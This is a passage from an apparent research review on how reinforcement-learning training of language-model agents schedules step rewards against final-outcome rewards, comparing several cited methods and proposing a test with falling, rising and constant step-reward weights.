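Other developers reduce step rewards on a schedule. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends rewarding progress frequently early on, then tapering those rewards, while rewarding the final goal throughout. *Atom-Searcher* (2025) steadily lowers the weight on step rewards as it trains a research agent. It argues that an inexperienced agent often has useful thoughts but rarely reaches a right answer, so outcome rewards alone would penalize those thoughts. *SE-Search* (2026) gradually reduces a reward for search queries to keep training stable. *ChipSeek*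 (2025), which trains models to write chip design code, ties the change to success rates instead of time. It starts with rewards for correct syntax and format, and shifts towards rewarding working designs as the model masters the basics.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does the opposite, increasing the step rewards for correct solutions as the share of successful attempts grows. On hard problems, the outcome dominates so that the model is free to explore. Once the model can solve a problem reliably, larger step rewards penalize faulty reasoning. VeriGate would use no step scores at that point because it uses them to find a first success, whereas this method uses them to improve reasoning that already works.

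No study seems to have clearly shown yet that step rewards should fade as a policy improves. *CM2*, described earlier, makes the idea plausible, because training with step credit was fastest at first but collapsed earlier than training with whole-attempt credit. VeriGate's results support using an unreliable judge only on problems where outcome rewards provide no training signal, which is different from withdrawing the judge over time. A direct test would train copies of one policy with falling, rising and constant weights on the step rewards, all with the same average. The averages need to match because a weight that fell from 1 to 0 could beat a constant weight of 1 if less step feedback were better throughout training, rather than specifically towards the end.
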